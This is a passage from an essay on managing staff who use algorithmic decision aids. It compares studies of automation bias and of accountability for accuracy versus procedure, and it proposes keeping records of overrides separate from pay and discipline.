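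No employer tracked disagreement in the experiment, so it does not show how much withholding the tool's advice would help workers who fear the consequences of overriding it. The method also requires data on how staff decide without the tool, and their strengths may change as they gain experience or come to depend on it. Staff lose the occasional good warning about a type of case they usually handle well.

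### Accountability for accuracy or for procedure

Under any of these arrangements, employers still have to decide what to hold staff accountable for. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students were held accountable for different aspects of a simulated flying task. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that come from relying on an automated aid. This supports holding staff accountable for whether their decisions are right rather than for whether they agree with the algorithm.

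Results on accountability are mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 students who had to identify targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who were held accountable. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but they may have been more careful people already, so an employer cannot assume that announcing accountability will make workers feel accountable.

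Workers can be held accountable for their procedure, meaning whether they consulted the right information and weighed it sensibly, whatever the outcome. This suits decisions whose outcomes are hidden or unlucky. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that accountability for procedure could improve the quality of people's judgments, while accountability for results alone did not reliably do so. But in a forecasting tournament of more than a thousand people, which Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2017, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over ten months. Those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge.

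The tournament's forecasters eventually learned whether they had been right. A retailer could similarly hold its managers accountable for accuracy, but a child-protection hotline has to rely more on accountability for procedure. Neither approach works if staff think the reviewer has already decided which answer is acceptable. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often makes people work harder and decide better, but that anticipating someone else's preferences can make their decisions worse. If a procedural checklist included the question "Did you follow the tool?", staff would again be working to an adherence target.

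### Keeping override data away from pay and discipline

An organisation can use overrides to improve its software without telling line managers who made them. American pilots have long reported safety problems to NASA, which removes their names, rather than to the regulator that could penalise them. A hotline could likewise send its override records to analysts who look for faults in the tool. It could then judge staff on blind reviews of their work.

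Almog's Upwork experiment gives this idea some direct support, because workers' final answers were more accurate when the evaluator could not see how much they relied on the AI. The company told these workers that the evaluator would never receive that information, so they did not have to trust a promise about how the company would use it.

A promise is harder to believe when the employer already holds the names. Reassuring workers on Upwork had no effect, though the reassurance was about their reputation, not their privacy. Staff have more reason for trust if an outside body holds the names or the system deletes them after a fixed period. Publishing only group totals does little to hide individuals in an office with three supervisors. Courts can also demand records that managers have agreed not to use. A judge ordered UnitedHealth, for example, to hand over coordinators' evaluation and disciplinary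 files.

Confidentiality prevents an organisation from identifying and retraining a worker whose overrides are consistently bad. Blind reviews can still find her, but more slowly. An organisation also needs an exception for serious misconduct, such as a loan officer rejecting applicants because of their race. It should define that exception narrowly and in advance, because staff will judge the promise of confidentiality by the first case in which managers break it.

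### Comparisons still to make

None of these studies compares value added, blind review, placed errors, two-sided reasons, recorded first judgments or selective recommendations with giving managers a plain override rate. Almog's experiment comes closest to such a test for separating the data, but it compares accuracy alone with accuracy plus a measure of reliance.

A retailer could run the missing comparison for value added fairly cheaply because it already records its sales. It could randomly assign regions to receive reports on their managers' override rates, reports on value added, or no report. Assigning whole regions would make managers less likely to discuss the reports with managers in other groups. The main result should be the error across all final forecasts, including those that nobody changed. The retailer should also store the original inputs so that it can tell whether managers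 started altering them.
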